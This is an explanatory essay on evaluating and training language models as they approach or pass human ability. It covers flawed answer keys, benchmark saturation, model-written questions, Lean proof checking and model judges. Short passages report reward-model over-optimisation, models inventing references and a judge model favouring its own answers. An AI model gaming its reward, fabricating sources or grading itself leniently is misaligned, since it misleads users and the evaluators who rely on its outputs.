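# Evaluating and training language models that match or surpass human ability

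## How language models are normally tested and trained

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models with a user interface. Developers mostly measure how good a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose answers someone wrote beforehand. This is a form of supervised evaluation, in which people assumed to know better than the model provide the answers or judgments that determine its score. Developers improve models mostly through supervised training, in which the model learns from answers or judgments provided by such people.

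School exams work this way, which is acceptable because the teacher knows more than the pupil. In 2026, several groups of researchers argued that the people who test language models are losing this advantage. They proposed other ways to test and train models, especially by having models write hard questions. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which parts of the ordinary procedure need a more knowledgeable human.

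### One question, from writer to score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. One question is about a small oval bone in hummingbirds, which is embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The answer is the number of paired tendons this bone supports.

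Contributors had to submit an answer and a written explanation with each such question. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Software first tested each question on several of the leading models of the day. A question with an exact answer went on to review only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go on if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test and went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the field. The reviewers first suggested improvements, and in a second round they and the organisers picked the questions to keep.

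Reviewers did not have to check an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. At first, the organisers therefore relied largely on contributors to supply correct answers for the answer key, which researchers also call ground truth. The organisers knew this was a weakness. They paid for error reports after release and had experts audit samples of 200 questions, from which they estimated that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public set. In an outside check of the physics questions, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a similar rate, with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions reviewed closely. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For instance, a question on metal fatigue assumed a limit of ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that picks one million is marked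 wrong.

Marking is comparatively easy. Each model under test writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a second model checks whether that answer matches the key, treating a fraction and the equivalent decimal as the same. The second model is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any other answer, so it doesn't need to know the subject of the question. It relies entirely on the key, so a correct answer scores zero if the key is wrong.

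Longer answers need more elaborate marking, but the key stays at the centre. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark made from Japanese financial certification exams, shows the current practice for each format:

- For multiple choice, a program extracts the chosen option.
- For short answers, a judge model accepts any equivalent wording.
- Forms earn the fraction of blanks that match the key.
- For essays, the key points of the reference answer become a checklist, and the score is the fraction of points that the essay covers.

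Replacing the judge model with one from another company gave closely matching scores. This suggests that the original judge was reliable, but it can't reveal a mistake in the answer key, because both judges used the same key.

The benchmark score is the percentage of questions marked correct. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, or about 68 questions out of 2,500. But GPT-4o had also helped screen the submissions, which removed nearly every question it could answer. Phan and colleagues say the low first scores were partly by design. Such a score depends on the model, but also on who chose the questions and which models they were trying to defeat.

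### Where human judgment enters training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. When asked for the capital of France, it may respond with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in its training text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses this example to explain why developers add a further phase, post-training. Developers use human judgment in three places in that phase.

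The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning, which uses worked examples. People write questions with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 in the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, and people wrote most of them. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other language models.

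The other two places both involve reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. Over many trials, it comes to favour the actions that earned reward, and so learns to heat the room when it is cold. No one programs this rule into the thermostat, but someone has to decide what to reward.

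The reward for a language model can come from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a separate reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how much people would like it. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. (Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices.) The reward model only approximates the raters' preferences, so too much training against it can lead the language model to produce answers that score well but that people do not like.

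The reward can also come from known answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems, defines it as training on a reward of 0 or 1 that a program can compute, by comparing a mathematical answer with the answer key or running code against a set of tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version, in which the model attempts each question many times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every difference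 from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Difficulty therefore matters as much in training as in testing, because a question is useful only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes gets it wrong.

Not every model goes through all of these stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model with published training data, reports gains from training on examples, then on preferences, then on verifiable rewards. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says developers working on reasoning and on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) often skip the preference stage.

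All three methods rely on a target that someone supplied. Yang and colleagues make this the bottom rung of a five-rung ladder, where a person provides an answer, preference or judgment for each item of training data. They also point out that with verifiable rewards, scoring is automatic but each new task still needs a new answer or set of tests, so automatic scoring does not by itself remove the need for people.

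Standard methods assume that the supervisor who provides the target knows at least as much as the model about the item in question. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says that standard approaches require a supervisor more capable than the model under evaluation. That seems right for worked examples, where the model is copying. It is too strong for preferences, since a rater can recognise a better answer without being able to write it, and for code, since a person can write a good test for a program that they could not have written. The supervisor can also be another language model, as it was for most of Tülu 3's examples, and the method then assumes that this other model knows better.

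### Answering, checking and asking

"Better than people" can mean at least three things here: better at answering questions, better at checking answers, or better at writing questions. Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, even in simple arithmetic. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. So people could still mark a model's work even if it answered far better than any person. In other cases checking is hard too, as with a long proof that contains one hard-to-spot error. Pratt and colleagues cite benchmarks that test marking as a separate ability, including one that measures how accurately models grade mathematical proofs.

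Writing a question that separates two strong candidates takes more than knowing the answer, because the examiner has to judge what one candidate can do and the other can't. Pratt and colleagues argue that it takes all the skills needed to answer the question, and more. In the first large comparison, *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models set mathematics problems for one another. The results suggest that the best solvers are not always the best at writing problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best solver, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems. Grok 4.20, from xAI, came seventh at solving and last at writing. Each model wrote only 30 problems, so the exact rankings deserve little weight.

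### Ratings and rankings

A percentage makes sense when every model sits the same exam. When the questions keep changing, or when models compete, researchers use ratings: numbers for ability and difficulty that they infer from who beat whom. Three traditions arrived at the same formula. The Rasch model comes from educational testing and pits a test-taker against a question, the Bradley-Terry model compares any two items, and Elo ratings come from chess. In the version for questions,

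P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

where e is about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. For a contest between two players, the opponent's ability takes the place of difficulty. Elo ratings use a larger scale, on which one unit becomes 400/ln 10, or about 174 points.

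| Lead in units | Lead in Elo points | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.58 | 100 | 64% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
| 2.30 | 400 | 91% |

A computer finds the ratings by searching for the values that make the observed results most probable. The formula uses only the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 500 points to all of them would not change any prediction. Xu and colleagues therefore set the scale by fixing one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, at 1500. On that scale, GPT-5.4 has a solving rating of 2268 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 2214, so GPT-5.4 should succeed about 58% of the time on a problem that Gemini solves half the time. These ratings do not measure an absolute amount of mathematical ability and cannot be compared with ratings from a different pool.

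The method also has trouble at the extremes. About 39% of the valid problems in *MathDuels* were solved by every model that tried them. Such results show that a problem is easy for these models but not how easy, and the raw formula would lower its estimated difficulty without limit. Xu and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on extreme values.

The reward models used in training use the same formula. In Lambert's derivation, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the reward model gives 2 to the answer the rater chose and 1 to the other, it assigns that choice a 73% chance, and its penalty, the negative logarithm of that chance, is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the penalty would be 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to make these penalties small across all the raters' choices.

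Researchers often use a rank correlation to measure how closely two tests agree on the order of models. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It depends only on the order, so two tests can have a rank correlation of 1 even if the best model wins narrowly on one and by a wide margin on the other.

Pratt and colleagues built Ask-E, a system that tests and trains models' ability to write questions at a chosen difficulty. Their August 2026 paper ends by claiming that, as models match and surpass human ability, "the field will need to move beyond standard supervised evaluation and training regimes".

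## Why tests written by people may stop working

The argument behind this claim has four premises:

1. A question separates two models only if one of them passes it and the other fails.
2. Writing such questions, with answers that one can trust, takes ability close to the models' own or above it.
3. Models now match or exceed people on much of what tests cover.
4. Models can write the questions instead, and writing them well is itself a test of ability.

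Together, the first three premises imply that people will run out of questions that can rank the best models. Premise 4 is about what could replace those questions. It could be true even if people never ran out, but then there would be much less reason to use the replacement.

### Which questions separate models

A test can separate models only if some score higher than others. Pratt and colleagues give two examples of tasks that don't separate the leading models, which are grade-school arithmetic, because the models now all get it right, and guessing a number between one and a million, because they all get it wrong.

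The rating formula shows how a test gradually becomes worse at telling models apart. If two models' abilities are one unit apart, the better model succeeds on 62% of questions with a difficulty halfway between them, and the weaker one on 38%. If the questions are four units easier, the rates become 98.9% and 97.1%. Telling the two models apart with the same confidence then takes about 15 times as many questions.

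Researchers call a test saturated once the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* that mathematics tests have been saturating faster and faster. GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, had been out for about three years when a model first passed 90%. xAI's Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the problems from AIME 2025, an American competition for strong school pupils, when they came out.

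FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024, looked much harder. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. But Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

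The hardest part of FrontierMath is a separate set called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of its 48 problems in an early result. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem, and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. This means that at least one AI attempt has succeeded on each problem, but not every leading model necessarily scores near 100%, so Tier 4 may still separate some of them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, which makes its own models' results a little harder to interpret.

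### Whether people can still write them

People have been writing questions to make particular models fail for years. On Dynabench, a platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, contributors saw how a model responded to each example they wrote and could keep trying until the model made a mistake. Other people checked that the example was fair. Once developers had trained a better model, the process could start again. Most contributors needed no expertise, because the tasks were things like judging whether a review was positive or answering a question about a paragraph.

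Humanity's Last Exam used much the same method four years later, but the organisers needed specialists and offered them $500,000 in prizes. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, GPT-4o scored 2.7% in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3, released late that year, scored 48.4%. The highest meaningful score is probably well below 100%, because some answers in the key are disputed.

Wrong answers were a bigger problem in FrontierMath. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 had errors. But in May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

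These repairs also make the jump from 40% to 94% harder to interpret. Marro and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 40.7% on the main set in December 2025, before the corrections. If a third of the problems were unwinnable at that time, a perfect model would have scored about 67%, and GPT-5.2 Pro already had around 61% of the available marks. Models still improved a lot in nine months, but by less than the difference in raw scores.

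Tests of programming have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check the fix. Three engineers reviewed each task before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. For instance, one hidden test imports a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it calls the function something else.

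That comes to 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the full set. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Tests close to saturation generally have this problem, because faulty questions make up a growing share of failures as models get more of the sound ones right. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, and the page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

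Some models had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not. The parameter appears in the project's public release notes. Such contamination can make a test unreliable even when its writers understand the subject well.

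OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. The leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must be passing some of them, equal to at least a tenth of all tasks. Some of the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

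None of this shows that models have surpassed the people who write programming tests. A competent engineer can see that a test shouldn't require a function name that the task doesn't specify. OpenAI blames the source material, since programmers wrote these tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, human engineers identified 249 broken tasks, while the review led by AI agents identified 200. The FrontierMath errors are better evidence for premise 2, because an AI-assisted review found mistakes that experts had missed in their own subject.

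### Where models stand against people

In August 2026, Pratt and colleagues judged the best models to be on a par with world-class high-school students in mathematics, which was probably an underestimate even then. Todd recalls a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

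Mathematicians could still write hard new questions that summer. First Proof is a series of research-level problems meant to show how useful AI is to working mathematicians. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch. But ten problems is a small sample, and models have improved since June.

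Premise 3 also concerns only what tests cover, and most tests consist of short, tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest task AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If that is roughly right, people could still write informative tests by setting longer and messier tasks. Such tests would take more work to write and mark, but their writers wouldn't need to be better mathematicians than the models.

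### Questions that people find easy

Another way to make a model fail is to ask it something simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that should be easy for most people. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, which might change the names or rearrange the picture. An original had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense, and a model's failure on it had to seem absurd. At least one of five leading models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Four people then tried the question without calculators, web search or AI, and Kelly and colleagues kept it only if at least three succeeded.

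Each model attempted every question six times. The main score is the chance that 16 attempts, picked at random with four from each of the four questions in a family, are all correct. Suppose a model fails only one of its 24 attempts at a family. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts at the question it failed once, and only five of them leave out the failure, so the family scores 1/3.

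This strict scoring spreads the models out:

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | All 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The gap between the first and last of these models widens from 6.6 points to 29.4. So people wrote questions in 2026 that separate the best models, and they needed no special expertise to do it.

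This is a problem for premise 2 as stated, which treats ability as a single quantity. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. Kelly and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between how difficult people and models found each type of question. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Someone who couldn't follow a model's proofs might still write a question about a picture that the model gets wrong. The premise is more plausible if it says the writer needs an advantage in the particular skill being tested.

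Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. A single human tester got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on a single attempt at the whole set. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 attempts right.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of the questions and all four right on 97.5%. It almost always answers a given question right every time or wrong every time, so its failures mostly reflect a few blind spots rather than inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues finished writing the variants in late July 2026, and by November the top score was already 92.4%, so this test may also saturate soon.

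Writing easy questions was also error-prone. Of the 251 families that the human testers found easy enough, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115, or 46%, because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or problems with automatic marking. This is similar to the share of FrontierMath problems that needed correction or removal, although Kelly and colleagues caught the faults before release and applied a broader standard. A high error rate alone therefore doesn't show that the subject has become too hard for the writers.

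### Questions nobody has answered

People can also ask questions that they can't answer themselves. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 of his problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, so the test's writers don't need to know the answers.

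With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the four other models solved none, so the test can't rank those four. Pratt and colleagues point out that people can know a problem is too hard for a solver without knowing how to solve it. But people usually can't tell how much too hard it is. Pratt and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that every model would fail. By November, Kelly and colleagues could cite a Lean formalisation of a generalised version of it.

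Open problems therefore weaken the part of premise 2 about trustworthy answers. They are less helpful as a source of questions at the right difficulty, because that depends on which problems happen to be just within reach of the best models.

### The post-comprehension regime

Marro and colleagues use the term "post-comprehension regime" for a situation in which existing ways of benchmarking can't measure any significant improvement in the leading models. In this regime, they say, at least one of four conditions is true:

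- People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier of what models can do.
- Trustworthy reference answers are unavailable. Even if a model proposes an answer, people cannot verify it.
- People cannot feasibly judge an answer as a whole.
- Labels of difficulty lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

Strictly, this describes what to expect once benchmarking has failed, so finding that one condition holds doesn't prove that benchmarking has failed. Marro and colleagues also waver on whether the regime has arrived. In their abstract, they describe what will happen if models keep improving, but in their introduction, they say that the shift is already under way.

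The condition that people can no longer write questions the best models fail is close to true for mathematics problems with short, known answers, given the scores on FrontierMath. It was not quite true for research-level proofs in June, when the best model still missed three or four of the First Proof problems, and it is false for questions about pictures. In programming, people can evidently write tasks that the best models fail, but many of those tasks are unfair.

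People can often still check a reference answer once someone points out a possible mistake. Epoch AI said it believed most of the errors flagged with AI assistance in FrontierMath were real, but it planned a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. It is less clear whether people can do this in specialised science, because the experts who disagreed with the answer key to Humanity's Last Exam might themselves have been wrong in some cases.

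So far, the main difficulty in judging whole answers has been the time it takes. Marro and colleagues contrast checking every step of a 50-page proof with checking one step that someone has challenged. They had people rule only on specific alleged errors, and only when a panel of models disagreed, yet this still took people with advanced degrees about 90 hours. Marking all 2,464 answers in full would have taken far longer. In programming, by contrast, five engineers were able to reach a judgment on each of the 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that an automated filter had flagged.

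The last condition has the most evidence. Reviewers of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified let through many faulty questions, which for a while looked like questions that were too hard for current models. In both cases, people found the faults later, after failed attempts or AI tools had shown them where to look. OpenAI says such flaws have recently become easier to find because models can inspect tests in much more depth. Epoch AI now audits other groups' benchmarks too, through an initiative that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

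This affects premise 2. If the comparison is between a model and an unaided person, the person is already struggling in mathematics. But test writers can also use models, and a mathematician with a good model may be able to write and check questions that neither could manage alone. How long such a team will keep its advantage over the model alone is an open question, and the sources don't measure it. For now, no field clearly meets the whole definition. Mathematics with short, known answers comes closest, and even there, new research problems and open conjectures can still be used to measure progress.

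### How much of testing the argument covers

The argument is strongest for ranking the best models on hard questions with known answers. Much testing instead checks whether a standard is met, and Premise 1 is irrelevant to such tests. A driving test is still useful when most candidates pass, because it shows whether each driver meets the standard. Similarly, a hospital might want to know whether a model can read a handwritten label every time, and it would be good news if every model could.

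Old tests also keep working for weaker models. The small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got all 16 attempts right in only 18.6% of the families in Humanity's First Exam, so the test can still show whether the next small model is better. Many companies choose between small, cheap models, and people can keep writing useful questions for testing these models for some time.

Errors in a test's answer key do limited damage when models score 40%, since most of the failures are real. But a key with errors in 5% of its answers can't establish that a model is right 99% of the time. A test of whether a model meets a high standard therefore needs much more careful checking than a test that ranks the leading models, though it may need easier questions.

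## Keeping the questions but replacing the human answer key

Researchers can keep using ordinary tests when human answer keys are faulty by replacing the key with another source: a better-informed model, a proof checker, a model acting as judge, the answers of other models, or the text that a model must predict. These are the cautious responses to the argument, since they change only what determines whether an answer is right.

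### A model with extra information

When a language model writes both the questions and the answer key from memory, the test mostly measures how closely other models resemble it, rather than their ability. Suppose 80% of the key is correct. If a stronger model gets 95% of the questions right and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, it will score only about 76%, because many of its correct answers won't match the key. A copy of the model that wrote the key, repeating every mistake, will score 100%.

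In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025) give the model that writes the questions what they call privileged information. GPT-4 writes history questions using relevant Wikipedia articles, and it writes mathematics problems together with Python code that computes the answers. The models being tested see only the questions. The writer doesn't have to be more able than the models it tests, because looking up a fact is easier than remembering it and running code is easier than calculating unaided. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the resulting items, ranging from 3% in mathematics and economics to 7.2% in science. ChatGPT answered about 60% of AutoBencher's questions correctly, compared with over 97% of those from an earlier system in which a model wrote questions from memory.

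AutoBencher also looks for topics on which models do badly. In each of eight rounds, it proposes five topics, writes 50 questions on each, tests a model on them and uses the scores to choose the next topics. This revealed some odd gaps. Google's Gemini Pro ranked about 6th on human-written economics questions but 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Some of the questions depend heavily on their source article. For a question about what happened to the ammonoids, a group of extinct sea animals, in the Permian extinction, the answer key requires one particular detail from the article. A palaeontologist might give a different answer that is just as good.

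A user can do something similar with any set of documents. In *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025), several models write questions about each passage and quote the words that support each answer. A program then drops questions whose quotations don't closely match the passage and merges near-duplicates. Annotators judged about 85% of a sample of 2,000 questions to be clear, sensible and answerable from the passage. The figure depended on which model wrote the questions. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 96%, but its questions were among the least varied.

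To test the whole method, Shashidhar and colleagues rebuilt seven subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, using a few Wikipedia pages for each, at a total cost of under $15. The models' average scores had the same order as on the original benchmark, a rank correlation of 1. But across the 56 pairings of a model with a subject, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only 0.30. So a cheap copy can probably rank models by overall performance, but it is a poor guide to how they compare on a single subject such as anatomy.

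Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had models write questions about passages that already had human-written questions. The tested models ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This supports using the method to test factual knowledge, which is most of what those passages contain.

Documents don't help much with questions that are harder than anything people have written down. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) present CHASE, a system that gives the question writer a different advantage. The writer builds a hard problem from easy parts, and so has the answer from the start. For example, a mathematics problem can begin with a school problem whose answer is that Jack has 4 pens. The writer adds that Jill has three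 times as many pens as Jack has now, and asks how many Jill has. The answer is now 12, but the problem doesn't state that Jack has 4, so a solver has to work that out first. The writer can extend the problem in the same way, up to a total of eight linked problems.

Two other models solve each new link separately, and CHASE discards the link if either disagrees with the writer's answer. The checkers solve only one easy link at a time, while the solver has to get every link right. A solver that gets 95% of such links right would solve a chain of eight about 66% of the time.

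GPT-4o-mini wrote the mathematics problems and then solved only 48.4% of them. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 65.4%. When Patel and colleagues simply prompted a model to make existing problems more complex, the three models they tested scored between 82.5% and 88.9%, and 34 of the 100 problems had errors. Building problems from parts made them harder, and checking each link probably led to fewer errors too.

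It is hard to tell how much cleaner the CHASE answer key is, because nobody checked every problem by hand. To make the benchmark harder, Patel and colleagues discarded roughly three quarters of the problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve. Problems with a wrong answer in the key would normally survive this step, so the filter raised the share of faulty problems along with the difficulty. The difficulty comes from the number of steps in each problem. A solver with 99.5% accuracy per step would finish 96% of the eight-step chains, and the test would be close to saturation.

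All these methods depend on withholding something from the model being tested. If the model can search the web, it can find the Wikipedia article, and if it can run code, it can compute the derivative. Testers can forbid both, but then they are testing models under conditions in which few people use them.

### A proof checker

In mathematics, a program can check whether a proof is correct without using an answer key. Lean, the language used in *FrontierMath Erdős*, relies on a small core program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic. The check works the same way no matter who wrote the proof, even if no person can follow it.

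OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a good example. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the switches. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting can take 2^n attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. According to the hypothesis, cleverer methods can reduce the rate of growth but can't avoid exponential growth. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the AI's refutation came with a proof checked in Lean.

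The check establishes that the formal statement is true, given its definitions. Someone still has to read how the Lean file defines an algorithm and its running time to confirm that the statement is what complexity theorists mean by the hypothesis. Suppose the definition had let a computer add, multiply and divide whole numbers of any size in a single step. Such a machine could solve 3-SAT quickly by packing an enormous number of cases into one number. A proof about it could pass every check in Lean without refuting the hypothesis, because no real computer works that way.

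Smaller mistakes are easier to make. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers include no negatives. A translator who forgets this can turn a hard conjecture into a trivial or false one. A proof can also rely on an extra axiom that someone slipped in, although Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

These are much smaller jobs than checking the proof. A proof may have one page of definitions and hundreds of pages of argument, and for a well-known problem many people can read the definitions. Fortnow also reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days. When people can follow a proof in ordinary mathematical language, they can see what it proves as well as check that it is correct.

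For premise 2, a proof checker removes most of the need for a trusted answer, but someone still has to state the question correctly. It also works only for questions that someone can state formally. These include most mathematics in principle, but not medical diagnoses or historical explanations.

### A model that judges without a key

Many questions have no source document or formal version. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 such questions that nobody seemed to have answered, and used models to judge the answers.

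They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites in the Stack Exchange network, where people post questions for strangers to answer. They used simple rules to select 33,916 questions that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had attracted plenty of views and votes. GPT-4o then attempted each question, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether the question was clear, answerable in principle, objective and hard. Human reviewers picked the final 500 from the 7,685 that remained. Most concern science and mathematics, but some ask for things like the title of a science-fiction book that the poster half remembers.

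Nie and colleagues accept that some of their questions may have gone unanswered because nobody bothered, rather than because they are hard, and that a model with good web search might answer those quickly.

Their judging models, which they call validators, are meant to filter out wrong answers before people review the rest. The standard validator works in three stages. It infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real one, then checks for errors of fact and logic, and then judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage runs three times, and the answer has to pass every time.

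Nie and colleagues tested the validators on Humanity's Last Exam without showing them the answer key. They report that as models improved, they got better at validating answers faster than they got better at producing them. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but correctly judged about 65% of other models' answers.

Those two percentages are not really comparable. A verdict is a choice between yes and no, so guessing gets half of them right. In the main experiment, only about 13% of the 500 answers were correct, so a validator that rejected everything would have been 87% accurate, which is better than any validator they built. It is more informative to ask how often a validator accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. The published figures imply the following:

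| Validator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, one simple prompt | 97% | 87% | 14% |
| o3, one simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 21% |
| o3, three stages | 34% | 11% | 31% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 25% | 6% | 40% |

The stronger model is much better than the weaker one at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the finding still holds in some form. But even the strictest validator accepted more wrong answers than right ones, and it rejected three quarters of the right answers.

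For 144 of the 500 unsolved questions, at least one model's answer passed the validator. Experts and the people who posted the questions were able to check 91 of these and confirmed a correct answer for 10. They may have settled the wrong answers first, since wrong answers are usually easier to identify. Depending on how many of the other 53 were also answered correctly, between 7% and 44% of the 144 questions have a correct answer. One common failure was an invented reference, which the validator could not look up.

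Validators were also bad at ranking models. Four different models each came first under at least one of the six validators tried, and Gemini's verdicts markedly favoured Gemini's own answers. The strongest validator did reproduce the true order, but on unsolved questions nobody would know which validator to believe. Nie and colleagues therefore rank models only by the answers that people have confirmed. (Asking a judge to point to a specific error, as Marro and colleagues do, gives people something smaller to check.)

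All of this concerns answers that are right or wrong. Judging which of two research ideas is better seems to be harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model that guessed would match or beat the best model's score about 4% of the time, and this was the highest score among the models tested, so luck may explain part of its lead over chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

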